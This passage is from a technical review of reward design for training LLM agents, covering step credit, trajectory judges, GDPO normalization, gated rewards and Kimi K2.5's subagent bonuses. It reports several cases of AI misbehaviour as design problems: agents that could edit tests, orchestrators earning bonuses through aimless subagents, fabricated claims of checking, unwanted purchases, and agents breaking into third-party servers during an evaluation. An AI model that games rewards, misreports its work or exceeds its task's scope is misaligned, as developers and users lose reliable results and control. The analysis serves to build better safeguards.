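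*BranPO* (2026) argues that step labels scale poorly and that deriving credit for steps from final outcomes is more promising. For example, a developer could restart the CeraVe search several times from just after step 55 and several times from just after step 56. If the searches usually succeed from just after step 55 but fail from just after step 56, step 56 was the mistake. This method doesn't need a judge to score individual steps, but *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) warns that branching at every step takes a lot of compute in long tasks.

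### Tests of the final state

In software engineering, an agent reads a repository, edits files and runs commands, perhaps for a hundred steps, and the usual outcome reward comes from running the project's tests on the result. The credit problem is the same as in search, but wrong patches can also pass the tests, as some did on SWE-bench Verified. The agent may also be able to change the tests, so the final check should use a copy it can't reach. *The Horizon Gap* mentions SWE-TRACE, a method that adds rubric-based process rewards to make long software tasks easier to learn.

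OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, uses scripts that inspect the files or settings an agent leaves behind. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited these scripts on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every run the scripts accepted was a real success. Among the rejected runs, one annotator found 37 successes and another found 35, with 34 in common. One agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the list of accepted names. Another had used shell commands instead of the mouse. A policy trained with these scripts as its reward would learn to avoid some good solutions.

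An agent that fails at the last of nine subgoals gets the same 0 as one that fails at the first. To tell them apart, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. Annotators labelled every step of the recorded runs, and the paper measures how well language models reproduce those labels. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the "yes" and "no" labels.

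| Question about a step | Human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Does it make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible at all? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal but much worse at recognizing progress. A reward for completed subgoals would therefore be more reliable than a reward for each helpful step, although credit assignment ideally needs the second. More reasoning made the judge worse at judging feasibility. It labeled 9.7% of cases infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting, while people labeled 15.3% infeasible. An agent rewarded by such a judge might learn to keep trying things that can't work.

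Judging all 305 runs cost about $250, or 82 cents each. At that price, judging one training pass over 1,000 tasks, with eight rollouts per task, would cost roughly $6,500.

### Judges that read the whole run

A trajectory judge grades a finished run from its record. For an agent that browses the web or operates a computer, the record is mostly screenshots. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested such judges on runs that six experts had labelled, using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. According to a later paper's summary, no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that a judge called successful had failed.

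That later paper, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. The judge writes a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. This matters in a long run, where only one screenshot in two hundred may be decisive.

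The verifier gives a process score from 0 to 1, which measures how well the agent carried out the task given the obstacles it met, and a separate outcome grade of success or failure. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page because it has no password can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome. The CeraVe search would fail on outcome and lose some process points for abandoning the evidence, but it would still score higher than a search that found nothing. This helps GRPO rank failed runs, but it doesn't solve the credit problem, because all 64 steps would still share one advantage.

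The table compares the verifier with two older judges on 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. The last column is $J$, defined earlier as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Judge | Underlying model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
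| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

The Universal Verifier rarely marks a failed run as a success, which is the more harmful error in training. But it rejects almost a third of successful runs, and its lead over WebVoyager in $J$ shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07 when both use GPT-5.2. On these runs, the newer model accounts for most of the gap in $J$, while the design mainly accounts for the low rate of accepted failures, although Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to design rather than the underlying model. On a second set of 140 runs, the verifier accepted only 1% of failures, but its developers had used those runs to improve it.

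The verifier agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but two people agreed only moderately about outcomes (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably missed real mistakes, though some may have deferred to a confident explanation.

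### Judges that check for themselves

Screenshots don't always show whether the agent completed the task. If the task is to save a document with certain settings, the last screenshot may look the same whether or not the agent saved it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judge request checks in the program itself after the agent has stopped. A second model, the probe, runs them and returns the results. If the task requires notes on every slide, a good judge has the probe look for one slide without notes, since one is enough to prove failure.

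The judge gets only one attempt at each run, because checking can change the program's state and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the state the agent left. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, so training instead compares the judge's rewards across different runs in a batch.

Averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks, a trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the benchmark scripts 74.1% of the time, while untrained judges from that size up to GPT-5.4 all reached 68% to 70%. On OSWorld, allowing up to two rounds of checks raised the trained judge's agreement from 74.1% to 82.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy for checking matters more than the judge's size. The effect of size varied by task, though. GPT-5.4 beat the small untrained judge by 8 points on desktop tasks but lost to it by 9.5 on mobile ones, and on OSWorld it reached 81.9%,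 almost the same as the trained judge.

Wang and colleagues also used the judge to train an agent, which few studies of trajectory judges do. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The agent solved 123 of 280 desktop tasks (43.9%) before training, 132 (47.1%) after training with the trained judge, and 128 (45.7%) after training with the untrained version. The four-task difference between the two judges could easily be chance. The probe rate during training was only 4.3%, so most of the rewards seem to have come from the recorded screenshots.

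### Rewards for economy

Outcome rewards don't discourage waste. *OSWorld-Pro* found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes spent more than 50 steps on actions unrelated to any subgoal, in runs where it completed them all. The obvious remedy is to subtract a little for each call. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains search agents, uses

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}}$$

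where the last term discourages very long runs and the $\lambda$s are weights.

Suppose an agent answers a type of question correctly 50% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after 20 searches. With a penalty of 0.01 per search, searching earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and guessing earns 0.5. At 0.02 per search, searching earns only 0.4, and training will teach the agent to guess. The break-even penalty is 0.015 per search. Once the agent has stopped searching, it may not start again even if the developer removes the penalty, because few rollouts will contain successful searches for training to reward.

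GRPO can make the problem worse. If all eight rollouts for a hard question fail, their rewards differ only by the penalty for tool calls, so training reinforces the rollout that stopped after the fewest calls. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only when the answer is correct. Even then, if all eight succeed with between 20 and 27 calls, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages large however small the penalty is. With evenly spread counts, the shortest run gets an advantage of 1.43 whether the penalty per call is 0.1 or 0.001.

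VeriCUA's judge has a more careful economy reward. A correct verdict earns more without a check, and a wrong verdict is penalized more without one. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 without a check and 0.8 with one, while a wrong verdict earns −1 without a check and −0.6 with one. If the judge is right 95% of the time from the screenshots alone and 97% of the time with a check, skipping the check earns 0.90 on average and checking earns 0.76. If those accuracies are 70% and 90%, skipping earns 0.40 and checking earns 0.66. The reward therefore favors checking when the screenshots leave real doubt. After training, the judge was more accurate than GPT-5.4 with worked examples, averaged over the three kinds of task, and used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens.

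### Kimi K2.5's reward for directing subagents

Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among subagents that work at the same time. For the CeraVe question, one could look into ingredients, another into company purchases and a third into the founder. The model that assigns the work is the orchestrator. Kimi Team train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents frozen, partly because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the plan was bad or a subagent made a mistake. The reward is

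$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the result of the whole task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is a bonus for starting subagents and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is a bonus for subtasks that they finish. PARL stands for parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

If the reward covered only the result, the orchestrator would tend to do everything itself, because subagents don't help until it has learned to divide work well, and its early attempts will often do worse than working alone. Kimi Team call this tendency serial collapse, and the bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent it.

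That bonus creates a new problem. The orchestrator can earn it just by starting subagents, which is much easier than giving them something useful to do. The table shows this with invented numbers. Both weights are 0.2, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is 1 if the orchestrator starts any subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of subtasks finished.

| What the orchestrator does | Result only | With bonus for starting | With both bonuses |
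|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts ten aimless subagents, none finishes, wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Starts three useful subagents, all finish, wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Works alone, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts three useful subagents, all finish, right answer | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

When every rollout gets a hard question wrong, the bonus for starting subagents rewards ten aimless ones as much as three useful ones, and more than working alone. Kimi Team call starting aimless subagents "spurious parallelism". The bonus for finishing subtasks gives the useful subagents a higher reward, but an orchestrator could still exploit it by assigning trivial subtasks, such as looking up how to spell L'Oréal.

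Kimi Team therefore reduce both weights to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the result. The bonuses help early on, when the orchestrator still has to learn that dividing work can be useful. If they stayed, they would keep rewarding the use of subagents on questions that one search could answer.

The limit on the length of a run also favours dividing work well. Kimi Team measure length in critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus, at each stage, those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 12, 15 and 40, the stage counts as 1 + 40 = 41 steps. Splitting the same work into 22, 22 and 23 steps reduces the count to 24. The count measures waiting time rather than computation, so ten extra subagents with five steps each would not increase it.

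On tasks that require gathering many facts, the system with subagents had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. These figures measure the benefit of the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the two bonuses.

### What a reward for success leaves out

An agent that guesses "CeraVe" and claims to have checked the founder's graduation year gets the same outcome reward as one that did check. An agent that admits it didn't find the answer gets the same 0 as one that makes up a brand. Lu and colleagues' step scores separate the second pair, since submitting a wrong answer loses a point. The Universal Verifier checks for false claims by grading each run twice, once with the screenshots and once without, and comparing the results.

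An agent that completes its task may also have done things the user didn't want. If a user asks for a laptop and the agent adds a warranty, a script that only checks the order for the laptop will pass it. A rubric written in advance is likely to miss the warranty too, because nobody can list every unwanted action. Rosset and colleagues therefore give their verifier a separate pass to look for side effects, which nearly always change the outcome to a failure. An agent can also exceed the task's scope in how it reaches the result. *OSWorld-Pro* cites a recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke into third-party servers during an evaluation.

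The reward needs a separate check for whether an action can be undone. An agent told to clear a folder can move the files to the trash or delete them permanently, and the folder is empty either way. Only a reward that examines the commands, rather than the folder, can favour moving the files to the trash, which is safer.

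## How are several rewards combined into one training signal?

An agent told to clear a folder could earn one reward for emptying it and another for moving the files to the trash rather than deleting them. GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout, so the developer must choose how to combine the two rewards into one number. That choice can determine whether training helps at all, as it did with Ye and colleagues' three caption rewards.

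### One reward per prompt, or several per rollout

A training run can use many rewards without combining two on the same rollout. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes routing tasks to different rewards by type. Tasks with a checkable answer get a rule-based reward, AI judges score responses to general requests, and visual tasks get their own graded rewards. RLAR automates this routing with an agent that picks a reward for each prompt.

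GRPO suits routing because it only compares rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a verifier gives two solutions to a mathematics problem 0 and 1, and a judge gives two drafts of a letter 2 and 9 out of 10. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so both groups have advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and the verifier and the judge don't need a common scale. K2.5's training objective subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be ±0.5 for the mathematics problem and ±3.5 for the letter, so developers have to put the rewards on similar scales themselves.

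Routing prevents rewards from conflicting within a rollout, but all the prompts still update one model, so the share of prompts with each kind of reward acts much like a weight on that reward. Routing also can't help when one rollout should meet several goals, such as code that should be correct, short and fast. This is why K2.5's judges supplement verified rewards on some tasks.

### Weighted sums

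The simplest way to combine rewards on one rollout is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add them up:

$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k$$

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write Python with a reward that adds up seven parts. A program gets 0.05 each for the right format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. It can earn up to 0.30 more for structural similarity to a reference solution, and up to 0.20 for running faster than that solution. A program that runs but fails a test, with a structural similarity of 0.8, gets 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64. A correct program with a similarity of 0.4 and no gain in speed gets 1.00 + 0.12 = 1.12. The small early rewards give partial credit to a model that can't yet pass the tests.

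A reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group. Suppose a verifier gives 0 or 1, a judge gives marks out of 10, and both have a weight of 1. If a correct answer gets a mark of 5 and a wrong one gets 8, the totals are 6 and 8, and training reinforces the wrong answer. Dividing the marks by 10 would fix this case. But if the judge gives nearly every answer a 7 or an 8, its divided marks will add almost the same amount to every total. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generators, ran into this problem when combining a learned preference score with a right-or-wrong checklist, and describes the weight between the two as extremely hard to tune.

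### Normalizing each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that adding first can also make GRPO give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Their example has two rollouts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1.

| Rewards of rollout 1 | Rewards of rollout 2 | Totals | Advantages, GRPO | Advantages, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
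| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2 | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under GRPO, a rollout that beats its rival on both rewards gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

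$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for rollout $i$. A last step subtracts the average of these advantages over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

In the table, GDPO changes only the strength of the update. GRPO without the standard deviation would also separate the first two rows, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. More importantly, in larger groups GDPO can separate rollouts that GRPO treats as equal. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the fourth is neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage of 0.50. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the correct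 rollout 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37, because correctness is rarer in this group. Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's rewards only through their total.

Liu and colleagues overstate this benefit in an example where three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages where GRPO gives zeros. But the first reward normalizes to 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second to −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so with equal weights GDPO's advantages are also zero. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout.

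### How much GDPO helped in its own tests

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues used ToolRL's 4,000 examples and its two rewards, one for format and one for correct calls. They trained each model five times and averaged the results. Replacing GRPO with GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy over three parts of BFCL from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its share of answers in the right format from 76.3% to 80.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and the share in the right format from 81.6% to 82.2%.

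GRPO without division by the standard deviation did worse than either on the smaller model, with 29.3% accuracy and no answers in the right format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranges over six points and the format reward over only one. When rollouts are equally correct, ordinary GRPO magnifies small differences in format, but without that division they stay small.

For mathematics, the policy got one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME problems, followed by the share of answers over the limit, both in percent. In the last row, the policy got the length reward only for correct answers.

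| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B, length reward only if correct | 55.4 / 85.6 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |

Shortening answers lowered accuracy somewhat on these hard problems, but less with GDPO. When the smallest model was trained with GRPO, its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept rising. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer answers over the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in only 10 and less accurate in four, so Liu and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong when applied to accuracy.

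The coding results are similar. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO's pass rate on test cases was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher across four benchmarks. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within 0.7 points. GDPO's share of over-long answers was still 2.7 to 4.1 points lower, and slightly fewer of its programs crashed.

### When the easy reward wins

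Learning to stop early is easier than learning to solve competition problems. In the mathematics runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached the full score for length within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness fell. Giving length a smaller weight is the obvious remedy, but in tests on the 7-billion-parameter model it had a clear effect only at a weight of 0.25. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long AIME answers changed by no more than 1.3 points.

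Suppose a model solves a hard problem 40% of the time with a long answer and 10% of the time with a short one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns an extra $w$, short answers earn $0.1 + w$ on average and long ones earn 0.4. Short answers earn more whenever $w$ is above 0.3, so the policy should still give short answers after $w$ is lowered from 1 to 0.5.

A gate removes this incentive by paying the easy reward only when the rollout meets the hard goal:

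$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the required score on the hard goal. In the example, short answers now earn $0.1(1+w)$, which is 0.2 with a weight of 1, so long answers are better. On an easier problem that the model solves 90% of the time at either length, short answers earn $0.9(1+w)$ and long ones 0.9. The gated reward therefore shortens answers mainly where this costs little accuracy.

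With this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, higher than before training, though 12.3% of its answers were over the limit. The weight also became useful again, as lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

A gated reward is only as reliable as the check it depends on, because if the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the policy receives the gated reward as well. If every rollout in a group fails the check, the gated reward provides no training signal.

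*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead filters whole groups of rollouts. It trains diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and one for tokens per step. If all 32 rollouts for a prompt are wrong, they differ only in speed, so training rewards the fastest wrong answer. The filter therefore discards a prompt unless at least one rollout is correct and the speeds differ enough to learn from. Without the filter, training eventually collapsed.

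*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few processors, reports that none of four GDPO runs beat a baseline with a correctness gate. Verma recommends gating secondary rewards rather than normalizing them alongside correctness. The two methods can also work together. Liu and colleagues got their best AIME score for the 7-billion-parameter model by using both.

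### When normalizing magnifies noise

GDPO can give too much weight to a tiny difference in scores, a weakness that doesn't appear in its example with zeros and ones. If a judge gives two rollouts 0.50 and 0.51, normalizing turns these scores into −0.7071 and 0.7071, the same values it would give for 0 and 1. Suppose the first rollout is correct and the second is wrong, so a verifier gives them 1 and 0. The totals are 1.50 and 0.51, so GRPO reinforces the correct rollout. Under GDPO with equal weights, the judge's difference of 0.01 counts as much as the verifier's difference of 1, so the two cancel and both advantages are zero.

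If that difference is random, it will favour the correct rollout half the time, and the errors will average out over many groups, though the updates will be noisier. A small but steady bias won't average out. For example, a judge that always scores the longer of two answers 0.01 higher would have the same influence as a verifier.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule. On each prompt, GDPO in effect multiplies reward $k$ by

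$$\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

where $\sigma_k(x)$ is the reward's standard deviation among the rollouts for prompt $x$. The less a reward varies on a prompt, the more each point of it counts there. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of agents whose reasoning deteriorates in training, proves a related result for a single reward. The lowest possible error of a normalized update grows as the variance shrinks, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it, other things being equal.

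Ordinary GRPO also scales tiny reward differences up to full strength, as with the penalty for tool calls, but only when the other rewards tie. GDPO has this problem even in groups where correctness already provides a clear signal because some rollouts are right and others wrong.

Rewards of 0 or 1 are much less vulnerable to this distortion. With four rollouts, the reward's standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58, unless all four get the same score. Groups of 16 allow more distortion, since a reward that only one rollout misses counts about twice as much per point as one that half of them miss. Most of Liu and colleagues' rewards took only two values, so their experiments are a fairly mild test of the problem.

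*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses a small constant in the denominator to handle rewards that barely vary. A constant of 0.0001, the value in Olaleye and colleagues' experiments, would lower the judge's advantage only from 0.71 to 0.70, whereas a minimum standard deviation of 0.1 would lower it to 0.05. A developer could also divide by the reward's spread over the whole batch, which is usually larger than its spread on one prompt.

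### What later comparisons found

Other teams have since compared GDPO with GRPO. Joarder and colleagues compared them on their two rewards that need no answer key, changing only whether they normalized the rewards before or after adding them. Hu, Jing and colleagues used their seven-part code reward to compare the methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tool calls with two, three or four rewards, and scored it from 0 to 1 on prompts it hadn't seen.

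| Test | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best accuracy during training | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Four coding benchmarks, 0.5B model | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Four coding benchmarks, 1.5B model | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Four coding benchmarks, 3B model | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Four coding benchmarks, 7B model | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| New tool calls, two rewards | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| New tool calls, three rewards | 0.397 | 0.446 |
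| New tool calls, four rewards | 0.519 | 0.516 |

GDPO is clearly ahead in two or three rows and about level in the rest. With three tool-calling rewards, the standard deviation of scores across seven random seeds was 0.076 for GRPO and 0.012 for GDPO, so GDPO's advantage there may come from avoiding occasional bad runs. Chen and colleagues report that vision-language models trained with GDPO were about 2% more accurate on average than those trained with GRPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training an image generator on either faithfulness or human preference alone made the other score worse, while combining the two with GDPO improved both.

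Hu and colleagues propose a different amendment, which keeps the total reward and changes only what GRPO divides it by:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of rollout $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's average and $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group. For two rewards, the denominator is 2 if they always rise and fall together, 1.41 if they are unrelated and 1 if their correlation is −0.5. All rollouts in a group share the same denominator, so the method changes how strongly each prompt affects the model but not the ranking of rollouts within a group.

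GDPO raised the average over the four coding benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 points compared with GRPO, with the largest gain at 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of 228 held-out LeetCode problems with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. The coding experiments compared only these two methods, so they don't show whether leaving out the standard deviation would work as well.

Correlated rewards can also lead to double counting. If correct answers are nearly always well formatted, adding both rewards counts much of the same success twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening the rewards, a statistical transformation that removes their correlations, before adding them. But with two rewards of weights $a \ge b$, the lighter one ends up with a negative weight whenever their correlation exceeds

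$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, whitening makes the effective format weight negative when the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. One GSM8K setup gave the format reward only for correct answers, which raised the correlation to about 0.98. The effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01, and the policy learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. Its average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool calls with three or four rewards, whitening raised the training reward in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower than with GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend whitening for improving accuracy.

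All these methods still use a set of weights to combine the rewards into one advantage. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes GDPO for this, arguing that conflicting preferences can interfere with each other in the update. If one reward favours longer answers and another favours shorter ones, normalization can put them on the same scale, but someone still has to choose between them.

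### Limits instead of weights

Sometimes a developer knows the acceptable limit but not the right weight. In the earlier example of an agent that pays a penalty for each search, 0.01 was harmless and 0.02 taught it to guess. It may be easier to state that no more than 5% of runs should exceed their budget, and let training find the penalty. In general form, the task is to maximize the average reward $r$ while keeping the average cost $c$ at or below a limit $d$. The standard approach trains the policy on

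$$r - \lambda c$$

and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar c - d)\big)$$

where $\bar c$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier moves. Suppose $c$ is 1 for a run over budget and 0 otherwise, the limit is 5%, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 2. If 15% of runs are over budget, $\lambda$ rises to 1.2. If the rate then drops to 3%, $\lambda$ falls to 1.16, and it goes on falling, to zero if necessary, while the rate stays below the limit.

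*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each budget size. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) mixes the two approaches, giving fixed weights to goals that can be traded against each other and adaptive multipliers to goals with a firm limit. In a run of only 20 steps in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the cost was above its limit and fell afterwards, as expected.

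As with the penalty for tool calls, dividing by GRPO's standard deviation can cancel the size of the multiplier $\lambda$. If two rollouts both complete the task but only one exceeds the budget, their advantages are ±0.71 however large $\lambda$ is. The budget study leaves out this division because it changes the objective the policy optimizes. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to reconstructing impaired speech, normalizes the reward and the constraint signal separately before applying the multiplier. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version in which the weights of the main reward and all the constraints add up to 1, so a rising multiplier reduces the weight of the main reward.

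A limit on the average doesn't control which runs exceed the budget. An agent could meet the 5% limit and still exceed its budget on all of the hardest tasks, if those make up 5% of the total. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the main reward, so a developer may want to cap the multiplier.

### Weights and phases that change during training

An adaptive multiplier responds to what the policy does, but a developer can also fix a schedule in advance. K2.5's bonuses for using subagents, for example, fade to zero. Chen and colleagues do the reverse and phase a reward in. Their model turns an image into a short list of facts that bear on the question, called a knowledge graph, and then answers from that list alone. The advantage at step $t$ is

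$$A = \big(1 - w(t)\big)\,A_{\text{image}} + w(t)\,A_{\text{graph}}, \qquad w(t) = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $A_{\text{image}}$ comes from the answer given with the image and the format of the response, $A_{\text{graph}}$ comes from the answer based on the graph and the graph's brevity, and $T$ is the length of the warm-up. A penalty on long graphs grows on the same schedule, so that the model can learn to build a useful graph before it has to build a short one. Taken literally, the formula gives the image answer and the format no weight at all once the warm-up ends, so the policy could lose what those rewards taught it.

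Toggle, a method that Kimi Team describe in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, switches a limit on length on and off. Kimi Team had found that models trained under a rigid token budget often couldn't make use of more tokens later. They cut their reasoning short even on complex problems that needed more. Toggle therefore alternates between two phases, each lasting a fixed number of training steps:

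$$\tilde r(x,y_i) = \begin{cases} r(x,y_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\bar r(x) < \tau \ \text{ or }\ |y_i| \le b(x)\} & \text{limited phase} \\ r(x,y_i) & \text{free phase} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average accuracy on problem $x$, $\tau$ is a threshold, $|y_i|$ is the length of the answer and $b(x)$ is the budget for that problem. The expression $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The budget is a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers, which Kimi Team measure once at the start of training.

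Suppose the accuracy threshold is 0.8 and the budget for a problem is 3,000 tokens. If seven of eight rollouts solve the problem, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens gets a reward of 0 in the limited phase and 1 in the free phase. If three of the eight solve it, the limit doesn't apply and the same answer gets 1 in both phases. Training therefore pushes the policy to be brief on a problem only after the policy can solve it reliably.

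Kimi Team tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, where it cut output tokens by 25% to 30% on average, with what the team calls a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but slightly lowered performance.

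For a problem the policy solves reliably, a correct short answer receives an average reward of 1 over the two phases, and a correct long answer receives 0.5. A gated reward function that stays constant across phases could give the same averages. The reported results compare K2 Thinking with and without Toggle, so they don't show whether alternating phases works better than such a constant reward function.

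## What do mixed rewards do to general capability?

When Kimi Team trained a model with Toggle on mathematics and programming alone, its answers to general science questions also became shorter. Rewards often affect tasks they don't score, and some of these effects are large enough to undo other training. A developer who mixes rewards therefore needs to know how each one affects the skills the others train, and whether it matters if the policy trains on them together or in turn.

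### Mathematics, chat or both

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a controlled test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics only, on chat only and on both. The checker math-verify compared the final answer to each mathematics problem with a key. Athene, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored chat replies to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

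The study used an online version of DPO, which makes new pairs from the policy's current answers at every step. It pairs a random correct answer with a random wrong one for mathematics problems, and the highest-scoring reply with the lowest for chat prompts. DPO uses only the winner and loser of each pair, so the two rewards don't need a common scale.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

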